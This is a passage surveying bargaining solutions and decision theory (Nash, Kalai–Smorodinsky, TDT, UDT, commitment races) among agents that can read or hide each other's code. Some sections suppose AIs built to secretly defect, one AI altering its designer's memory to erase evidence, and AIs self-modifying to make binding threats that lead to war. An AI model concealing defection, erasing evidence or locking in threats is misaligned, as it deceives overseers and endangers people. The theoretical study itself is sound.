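Economists have long studied how to choose among deals that everyone prefers to no deal. The best-known answer is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which is the deal with the highest product of the players' gains. Each player's gain is their payoff under the deal minus their payoff if the players reach no deal. The no-deal payoffs are called the disagreement point.

Nash's solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It always picks a Pareto-optimal deal, and it treats the players alike. Its choice stays the same if one player's utilities are all multiplied by a positive number, and if deals it didn't pick are removed. The condition about multiplying utilities matters because the players' utilities have no common unit, so the players cannot split them equally.

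Other rules satisfy different conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and get nothing if they disagree. Alice values every dollar equally, but for Bob, the value of money rises with the square root of the amount. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the first two rules below in a case like this, and *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends the third.

| Rule | Picks the split that | Alice | Bob |
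|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | has the highest product of gains | $6.67 | $3.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gives both the same fraction of the most they could gain | $6.18 | $3.82 |
| Relative utilitarian | has the highest sum of those fractions | $7.50 | $2.50 |

If Alice follows Nash's rule in the number-naming game, she names 7, the nearest whole number. If Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, he names 4. Their numbers total 11, so both get nothing, even though each asked for no more than a respectable theory of fairness would give them.

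Treutlein thinks that similar players could avoid this by converging on Nash's solution. It is simple, and several lines of argument lead to it. For example, if two players take turns making offers and every delay leaves them worse off, the deal they reach approaches Nash's as the loss from delay shrinks. He also found over ten times as many papers for Nash's solution as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky one in his literature searches. He concedes that Nash's came first and has a more famous name, which makes the count weak evidence about what players with a different history would choose. He also calls it a judgement of psychological plausibility that another player would look for plausible conditions and find the same ones.

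The players must also agree on the disagreement point. An earlier proposal on LessWrong defined fairness using only the Pareto frontier, but its author dropped it after Wei Dai helped expose a flaw. An extra move can guarantee a player more than the "fair" deal without changing the frontier, and that player would then have no reason to accept the deal.

### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

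Even players who want to be fair may disagree about what is fair. If Alice and Bob disagree and each refuses any deal that falls short of their own standard, they get nothing. But a player who accepts any deal better than nothing invites others to ask for more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed an intermediate rule under which Alice accepts less than she considers her fair share only if Bob also ends up with less than she considers fair for him.

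In his example, two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The other player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and they would get 14. That is more than the 8 you would get if both always defected, but anyone who knew you would accept could make the same demand, so you refuse. You could accept a deal that gave you 10 and them 11, because they would get less than the 12 you consider fair.

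When there is only one sum to divide, a player can apply the rule by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a proposer who offers part of $10 to a responder, who can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4. If the responder accepts 83% of the time, the proposer expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder expects $3.32. In general, if the proposer wants to keep *D* and the responder thinks only *F* is fair for the proposer, the responder accepts with a probability just below *F*/*D*.

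This would also have helped Alice and Bob. Bob thinks $6 for Alice and $4 for himself is fair, and sees from her code that she will name 7. He can name 3 with probability 85%, just under 6/7, and 4 otherwise. Alice then expects $5.95, so she gains nothing by favouring a theory that gives her more than $6. Bob expects $2.55, and they usually reach a deal. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, favours such a mild penalty because an unequal offer could be an honest mistake.

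People in experiments behave somewhat like this, but reject low offers more often. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 in 79% of cases and $3 in only 45%, whereas his formula gives 83% and 71%.

Under this rule, some deals that both players would prefer to nothing fall through. Stuart Armstrong had proved that a bargaining rule cannot always reach the Pareto frontier and also remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences, and Yudkowsky designed his rule to stay as close to the frontier as possible. Armstrong suggested an alternative in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. If you think 12 each is fair and the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, you get 11 and they get 12. This wastes less, but each player's standard then affects only the other's payoff, so a player could be stingy or spiteful without losing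 anything, whereas a player who demands more under Yudkowsky's rule also lowers their own payoff.

Neither version defines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a standard of fairness, and he acknowledges in *Ultimatum Game* that nobody has derived the rule from a decision theory. The rule limits the losses when players apply different standards, but similar players still do better if they use the same one.

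### Similar players with different values

Treutlein's bargaining model concerns similar agents in parts of the universe so distant that they can never affect each other. They have different values, but each cares about what happens everywhere. An agent can therefore act locally to benefit another's values, and take this as evidence that the other is doing the same in return. The agents are in effect playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means compromising.

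In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend them on Alice's values or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's values adds 1 to her utility, wherever it is spent. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so producing *x* utility for him in one place takes *x*²/2 units. If both spend everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under Nash's solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.85.

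Alice and Bob devote the same number of units to Bob's values because they use the same exchange rate between his utility and hers. Suppose instead that Alice uses 0.5 units to produce 1 for Bob, while Bob uses 3.125 units to produce 2.5 for himself. Bob gets 3.5 in all. If each had produced 1.75 for him, he would still have got 3.5, and about 0.56 more units would have been left for Alice.

Treutlein proved a general version of this for agents whose utilities are sums of what each agent contributes. The outcome is Pareto optimal if every agent maximizes the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. If two agents use different weights, and each agent's trade-offs between the different utilities vary smoothly, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. So when agents each give extra weight to their own values, they miss a possible gain.

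The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling the utilities to have the same variance and adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his counterexample, both players would get 0 by pursuing their own values, but the rescaled sum is highest when player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3, so player 1 would have no reason to take part. Treutlein therefore chooses a deal first, using a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution, and derives the weights from it.

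The agents also don't know who else exists or what the others value. Treutlein sorts them into types according to their values and circumstances. If there are *n* agents, one of type *t* has an expected utility of

(what it produces for itself) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (what an agent of type *t*′ produces for type *t*),

where *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability it assigns to any other agent being of type *t*′, and the sum runs over all types. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. A compromise then benefits type *t* if it gains more from the concessions of other types than it loses when agents of its own type make concessions.

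The less likely an agent thinks the other type is, the less it can gain. Treutlein works this out for two types that each expect most other agents to share their own values. The gains below are relative to the utility each would get without any compromise:

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain if utility rises with the square root of resources | Gain if utility rises with the logarithm of resources |
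|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes a billion units of resources. With square roots, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the probability, because each type gives less to the other and expects less in return. With logarithms, the first few resources devoted to any set of values do so much good that compromise is worthwhile even with an unlikely partner.

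Doubt about whether the others reason in the same way can have a similar effect. An agent multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that agents of that type decide as it does. With very many agents, the doubt makes no difference if this chance is the same for all types. The gains from cooperating shrink if an agent thinks that those who share its values are also more likely to share its reasoning. In a two-player game, doubt weakens the case for cooperating even if the chance is the same for all types.

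Treutlein assumes that all the agents start from the same probabilities for the types, and he leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining solution the others will choose. He finds no obvious disagreement point, since the agents never negotiate and so cannot fail to agree. One candidate is the outcome if each agent pursued only its own values, and another is the outcome if each threatened the others to strengthen its bargaining position. With three or more agents, some may do better by making a separate deal among themselves, and Nash's solution does not always prevent this.

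## Guarding against players who exploit cooperators

A player who cooperates with anyone who seems similar, or yields to anyone who can't back down, gives others a reason to seem similar or unable to back down. Fair-division rules limit what an opponent can openly demand. They offer less protection against an opponent who secretly plans to defect or has irrevocably committed to defecting.

### Chicken against a fixed defector

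In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player facing a certain defector does best to give way. LessWrong users discussed a version with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, cooperating means swerving and defecting means driving straight. Against a fixed defector, who drives straight whatever the other player does, a TDT player gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so it swerves and the defector gets 3. Two TDT players get only 2 each against each other, so each may want to become a fixed defector, but if both do, both get 0.

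The same numbers apply when one country threatens war unless a rival pays a tribute. The tribute transfers 1 to the threatening country, and a war leaves each country worse off by 2. The threatened country's rulers could vow to fight rather than pay, but the other country's rulers may have foreseen this and vowed not to back down.

The usual reply is that a TDT player who turns into a defector differs from a player who was always going to defect. An opponent who can see the difference will swerve for the original defector and drive straight at the convert. The convert then gets 0, so the TDT player gains nothing by converting.

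The opponent need not be that harsh. If they swerve for a convert with probability *y*, the convert gets 3*y* on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when *y* is below 2/3. Swerving slightly less than two thirds of the time therefore removes the temptation, and the opponent still gets almost 2/3 on average instead of 0. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers gives the same figure, since the convert wants 3 when a fair share is 2.

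If everyone knows and believes the policy, nobody converts, and the player never has to carry out the threat. If others doubt it, the policy may need to be harsher. Suppose the other player sees a one-in-four chance that the threat is a bluff and the player will always swerve. To deter them, the player's policy when not bluffing must be to swerve with a probability below 5/9. If the other player thinks a bluff is more than two-thirds likely, no threat will work.

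Vladimir Slepnev concluded from this game that the best response to TDT isn't necessarily TDT. For TDT to be in equilibrium with itself, it would need precautions against exploiters, such as a commitment to defect against a defector even when that looks like a mistake. His best idea was for players to work out a fair outcome using Nash's bargaining theory, demand their share, and punish anyone who refuses it, however much they lose by doing so. In this game, both players would get 2. He saw it as a serious drawback that players must then treat other players differently from the rest of the world. The theory doesn't include a way to distinguish a convert, whose punishment can deter the next one, from a boulder in the road, which can't be deterred.

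Another participant in these debates argued that any sensible decision theory will have this weakness. Such a theory must tell a driver to swerve for a boulder, and the boulder then in effect gets 3. When two followers of the theory meet, they are in the same position, so they must do equally well on average. No outcome in the table gives the players more than 4 in total, so neither can average more than 2. The boulder therefore does better against a follower of the theory than another follower would.

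### Two designers with hidden code

In Chicken, the players could see each other's strategies. Commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* argued at length about what happens when they can't. The dispute began with the earlier example of two designers whose AIs play one Prisoner's Dilemma with their code hidden, where each designer gets whatever their AI earns.

Wei Dai argued that each designer should make their AI defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other AI can't see whether this instruction is in the code, so adding it doesn't change the other AI's move. The ordinary dominance argument then applies, since defecting gives a better result whichever move the other AI makes.

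Dai disliked adding an exception to an otherwise general theory, and looked for another reason two TDT players would defect. Each would have to believe either that the other didn't use TDT or that their decisions were independent. The first belief would be false, and he couldn't see how the second could be true.

He then considered an AI that does whatever its creator would have wanted. It responds to each input with the output that its creator, given unlimited time, would have written in a giant table of instructions. An AI whose creator used CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acts after the AI exists, but it would defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If other players can't distinguish it from a TDT player, it does at least as well as a TDT player in the same world. But a world full of such AIs does worse than one full of TDT players.

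Yudkowsky argued that the designers' choices were not independent. He also replied that a TDT player would consider how likely designers were to build in a hidden exception, and would defect if the probability was high enough. He said an ordinary TDT player would defect anyway in any situation where a designer ought to program defection. Dai came to accept this for an AI that meets an alien AI and knows nothing about the alien AI's builder, because the first AI would estimate that few builders use TDT and would therefore defect.

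Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether other kinds of reasoners would become TDT players. Dai thought that an AI that always defects in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas would have no reason to change unless it could prove to others that it had changed. Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT player would adopt TDT only for dealings with those who saw its code after the change. But he thought people were not pure CDT reasoners and would find it silly to treat a predictor differently because it had looked five seconds before the change.

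### The man with the brain lesion

Suppose all skilled designers would cooperate except one, who has a brain lesion that makes him defect without affecting his ability to build AIs. Dai pointed out that this man would "take everyone else's lunch money", and thought this reduced Yudkowsky's position to absurdity.

One participant replied that the man was simply lucky. Nobody could copy his success by deliberately acquiring a lesion, because that would be a decision to defect, and similar designers would make it too. Yudkowsky added that the lesion must be rare and unpredictable. If enough designers had one, or gave themselves one, TDT players would expect defection and defect as well.

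The numbers bear out both sides. Assume that the designers can't recognise who has a lesion but know how common lesions are, and that all the others reason alike. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average results are:

| Designers with a lesion | A designer without one gets | A designer with one gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

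The designers without lesions are right to cooperate up to a share of two thirds, because they would get only 1 if they all defected. They also do worse than the men with lesions throughout that range.

Dai then replaced the lesion with a scenario in which Yudkowsky convinces everybody except one designer, who pretends to agree but builds an AI that defects. The AI then alters the designer's memory, which removes the last evidence. Dai argued that somebody is bound to resist persuasion, and that if smart players win, that designer must be the smart one. Yudkowsky asked why the other AIs would expect cooperation if building a defector was smart. Good predictors would foresee it and defect. The plan works only for a designer whose reasons are unusual enough that few others act on them.

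In another of Dai's examples, a designer can exploit TDT players openly. A host has two TDT players and invites the designer to submit a third program. The host shows its code to the other two, then picks two of the three at random to play one Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they face. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the reasoning runs as follows:

- If the designer submits a CDT player, each TDT player has an even chance of meeting the other one. At these odds they cooperate, as in the earlier example, and average 1.5. The CDT player gets 5 if the host picks it.
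- If the designer submits a TDT player, everyone cooperates and it gets 3.

Even a designer who follows TDT would therefore submit a CDT player. Yudkowsky suggested that the two TDT players could defect whenever someone submits a CDT player. This would lower their payoff from 1.5 to 1, but the CDT player would also get 1, so the designer would do better to submit a TDT player. The designer could resolve to submit a CDT player regardless, which would leave the TDT players with no reason to punish. Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky could say whose resolution would come first.

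Yudkowsky compared the CDT player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Cardboard can't respond to anything, so the TDT players have to take its move as given. It sometimes does better than they do, but that doesn't make it more rational. However, the designer chose the cardboard because of how the TDT players would respond, so they may have grounds for responding to its move as the designer's.

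### A minority among cooperators

Dai still regarded the problem as open in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). If a population consists mostly of TDT or UDT players, and nobody can recognise the few CDT players, the CDT players do better. They have no obvious reason to change, which makes it harder to present UDT as a clear improvement. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

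One commenter thought the result was nothing special, because it always helps if others believe your choice is linked to theirs and you know it isn't, just as it helps to be able to cheat when everyone thinks you can't. Another suggested that UDT players could gain in the same way. If 99% of them were in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms, those in red rooms could reason that their group is small enough to defect against the rest, while those in blue rooms would still do better by cooperating. The advantage would then come from being in a minority rather than from following CDT.

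However, a few UDT players among many CDT players gain nothing, because the majority defects against them. CDT is therefore harder to displace than UDT in a population where players can't see each other's decision theories.

A minority can also arise because players have different beliefs about their similarity. In one of Dai's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol all use TDT, and chance decides which two play. Alice and Bob believe their choices are linked to each other's but not to Carol's, and Carol agrees. Alice and Bob cooperate, Carol defects, and nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs. Yudkowsky doubted that capable players would accept this. He argued that Alice and Bob could make their cooperation depend on Carol's, and that all three would have a strong motive to find a way to avoid mutual defection. Dai answered that players with hidden code can't easily set such a condition,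 because Carol couldn't know about it.

The dispute therefore still leaves open how many strangers reason alike and whose policy the others must take as given.

### A match that proves nothing

Players with hidden code need some other evidence of similarity, and a true report that two players have made the same choice can be misleading. Gary Drescher exposed the underlying problem in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box with $1 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

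- The player would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million.
- A certain remote digit of pi, which the player can't calculate, is zero.

Suppose the player sees the million. If they leave the $1,000, the first statement is true, so the digit isn't zero. If they take both boxes, the first statement is false, so the digit is zero. Nobody can choose a digit of pi, but by the test Yudkowsky had given Drescher, the digit depends on the player's choice. A TDT player with a large enough bet on zero would therefore take both boxes to win it.

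A UDT player can avoid the mistake by judging the two policies before seeing the boxes, when the digit has a 10% chance of being zero. Leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million, and taking it if the large box is empty, averages $900,100, compared with $101,000 for always taking both boxes. The bet has the same value either way, as long as the player treats the digit as fixed.

Yudkowsky saw that his proposed repair also applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a reliable predictor says that Agent X will make the same choice as the player. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor might have found the match by simulating the player and looking at the paper. If the player cooperates because of the report, Agent X still defects and the player gets 0.

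His rule was to rely on a correlation only if it could be known before anyone had computed the player's decision. Comparing two programs and proving that they always agree establishes such a correlation, but running both and seeing the same answer does not. A player who ignored this difference would be easy to exploit, because anyone able to predict a defection could present an unrelated defector as a match.

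Some readers commenting on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* thought the player should cooperate with Agent X anyway. If the predictor is never wrong, the two choices must match, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. This argument works only if the predictor is certain to be right whatever the player does, which is a stronger assumption than a good track record. Drescher worried instead about the distinction Yudkowsky's repair needed between mathematical facts learned by reasoning and those learned by observation. A player who reads a theorem on the screen of an automatic prover seems to have learned it in both ways.

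### Three players and their descendants

In the examples so far, a defector gains once. Dai noted that cooperation needs a much higher proportion of cooperators if defectors can use their gains to multiply or acquire resources. If the gains keep compounding, even one defector might eventually take everything.

For example, suppose payoffs in the ordinary Dilemma are numbers of offspring, and 1% of a large population always defects. Everyone else uses TDT, can't recognise the defectors, and cares only about their own offspring. At first, TDT players average 2.97 offspring and defectors average 4.96. After ten generations, only about a quarter of the population uses TDT, which is below the one third needed for cooperation, so everyone defects.

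Reading code prevents exploitation when two players meet, but not necessarily when there are three. In the three-player dilemma described earlier, a cooperator gives each of the others 3 offspring and a defector gets 2 for itself. All three can read each other's code. Three TDT players cooperate and get 6 each. If one of the three always defects, the two TDT players still cooperate, because each then gets 3 from the other, compared with 2 if both defect. The defector gets 3 from each of them plus its own 2, for a total of 8.

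If *q* is the proportion of TDT players in a large population and the rest always defect, the average numbers of offspring are:

- for a TDT player, 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*)²
- for a defector, 2 + 6*q*²

TDT players have more offspring than defectors when their share of the population, *q*, is below one half, and fewer when it is above. The population therefore settles at half TDT players and half defectors, with an average of 3.5 offspring, whereas a population of only TDT players would average 6. If defecting instead gives a player 200 and cooperating gives every other player 201, defectors end up outnumbering TDT players by 100 to 1.

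CliqueBots do better than TDT players or defectors. In this game, a CliqueBot cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. Three CliqueBots get 6 each, the same as three TDT players. A CliqueBot that meets two TDT players defects and gets 8. Because CliqueBots also never give anything to a defector, they eventually take over a population of all three types, whatever the starting proportions.

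The TDT players nevertheless followed their instructions, which were to maximize their own number of offspring, not their number of grandchildren or their share of the population. Two TDT players facing a defector get 3 offspring each by cooperating and 2 each by defecting. The game's designer confirmed that this was the intended solution.

TDT players who wanted as many descendants as possible over the long run would choose differently. They would refuse to cooperate whenever a defector was in the group, each giving up one offspring to deny the defector six. The TDT players would then take over a population made up of both types. A designer therefore has to decide whether the player's payoff is its final goal or a resource for later encounters. If it is a resource, the payoff table should include the harm of helping a defector.

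### Commitment races

If players can gain by making others take their policy as given, each has a reason to commit before the others do. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes players who judge every act only by its expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. The first player to commit can therefore get far more than the other.

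Whether a player commits "first" depends on what they have already learned about the other player when they commit, not on clock time. A player who works out early on that the other will never back down has to take that into account. A player who commits before thinking about the other avoids this pressure but knows less about what would be wise.

The danger is that both players will commit without knowing that the other has. Suppose each player in the Chicken game above can commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other. Uncommitted players swerve when they meet a committed player and cooperate when they meet each other. In equilibrium, each player commits half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their encounters and average 1.5 each, compared with 2 if neither ever committed.

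Agents with good intentions may still end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their resolutions commit them to a war. In the earlier example of dividing $10, these two standards produced claims that together exceeded the total by only 49 cents.

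*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent players who foresee this may make commitments before they are wise enough to choose good ones. All of them would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves permanently. An AI might bind itself by changing its own code, and might also find it easier to prove that it had. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify more work on them.

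### Safeguards

Yudkowsky suggested in his exchange with Dai that a player should respond to offers but not to threats. If someone threatens to destroy both players unless they receive a ransom, paying gives others a reason to make the same threat. Accepting a trade that benefits both players encourages more such trades. To follow this rule, a player must tell threats from offers, and two players may disagree about that as easily as about fairness. Showing one's code doesn't fully protect a player either. Yudkowsky noted that blackmail might become more common if players could prove what their code would do, because their threats would be more credible.

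A player who can't tell fixed defectors from converts can still estimate how common fixed defectors are. In the Chicken game, suppose a proportion *f* of opponents will always drive straight on, and the rest will do so only if it pays. A player known to swerve every time gets 1 from everybody. A player known to swerve just under two thirds of the time gets about 2/3 from the fixed defectors and 2 from the others, an average of about 2 − 4*f*/3. This firmer policy is better as long as fewer than three quarters of the opponents are fixed defectors. The policy works only if the other opponents know it before they commit, so a player has a reason to make it public early.

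One proposed defense against commitment races is a compulsory waiting period during which no commitment is binding. At the end, each player confirms or withdraws their commitment, and can base that decision on what others have already decided. The proposal's author acknowledged that this would start new races over the confirmations, but hoped to make them manageable. The waiting period also needs an enforcer, and players who never communicate don't have one.

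Another idea is to choose a policy that makes openly accepting a fair outcome the other player's best option. A critic replied that finding such a policy requires thinking about what the other player will do, and that a player in a commitment race may fear that learning this will weaken their own position.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that players protect themselves by not simulating each other until they have committed. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and withdrew the claim that resisting the other player's influence is easy. The author still thought that if both sides had already committed to demands that overlapped slightly, the method might keep a small conflict from growing into a disaster.
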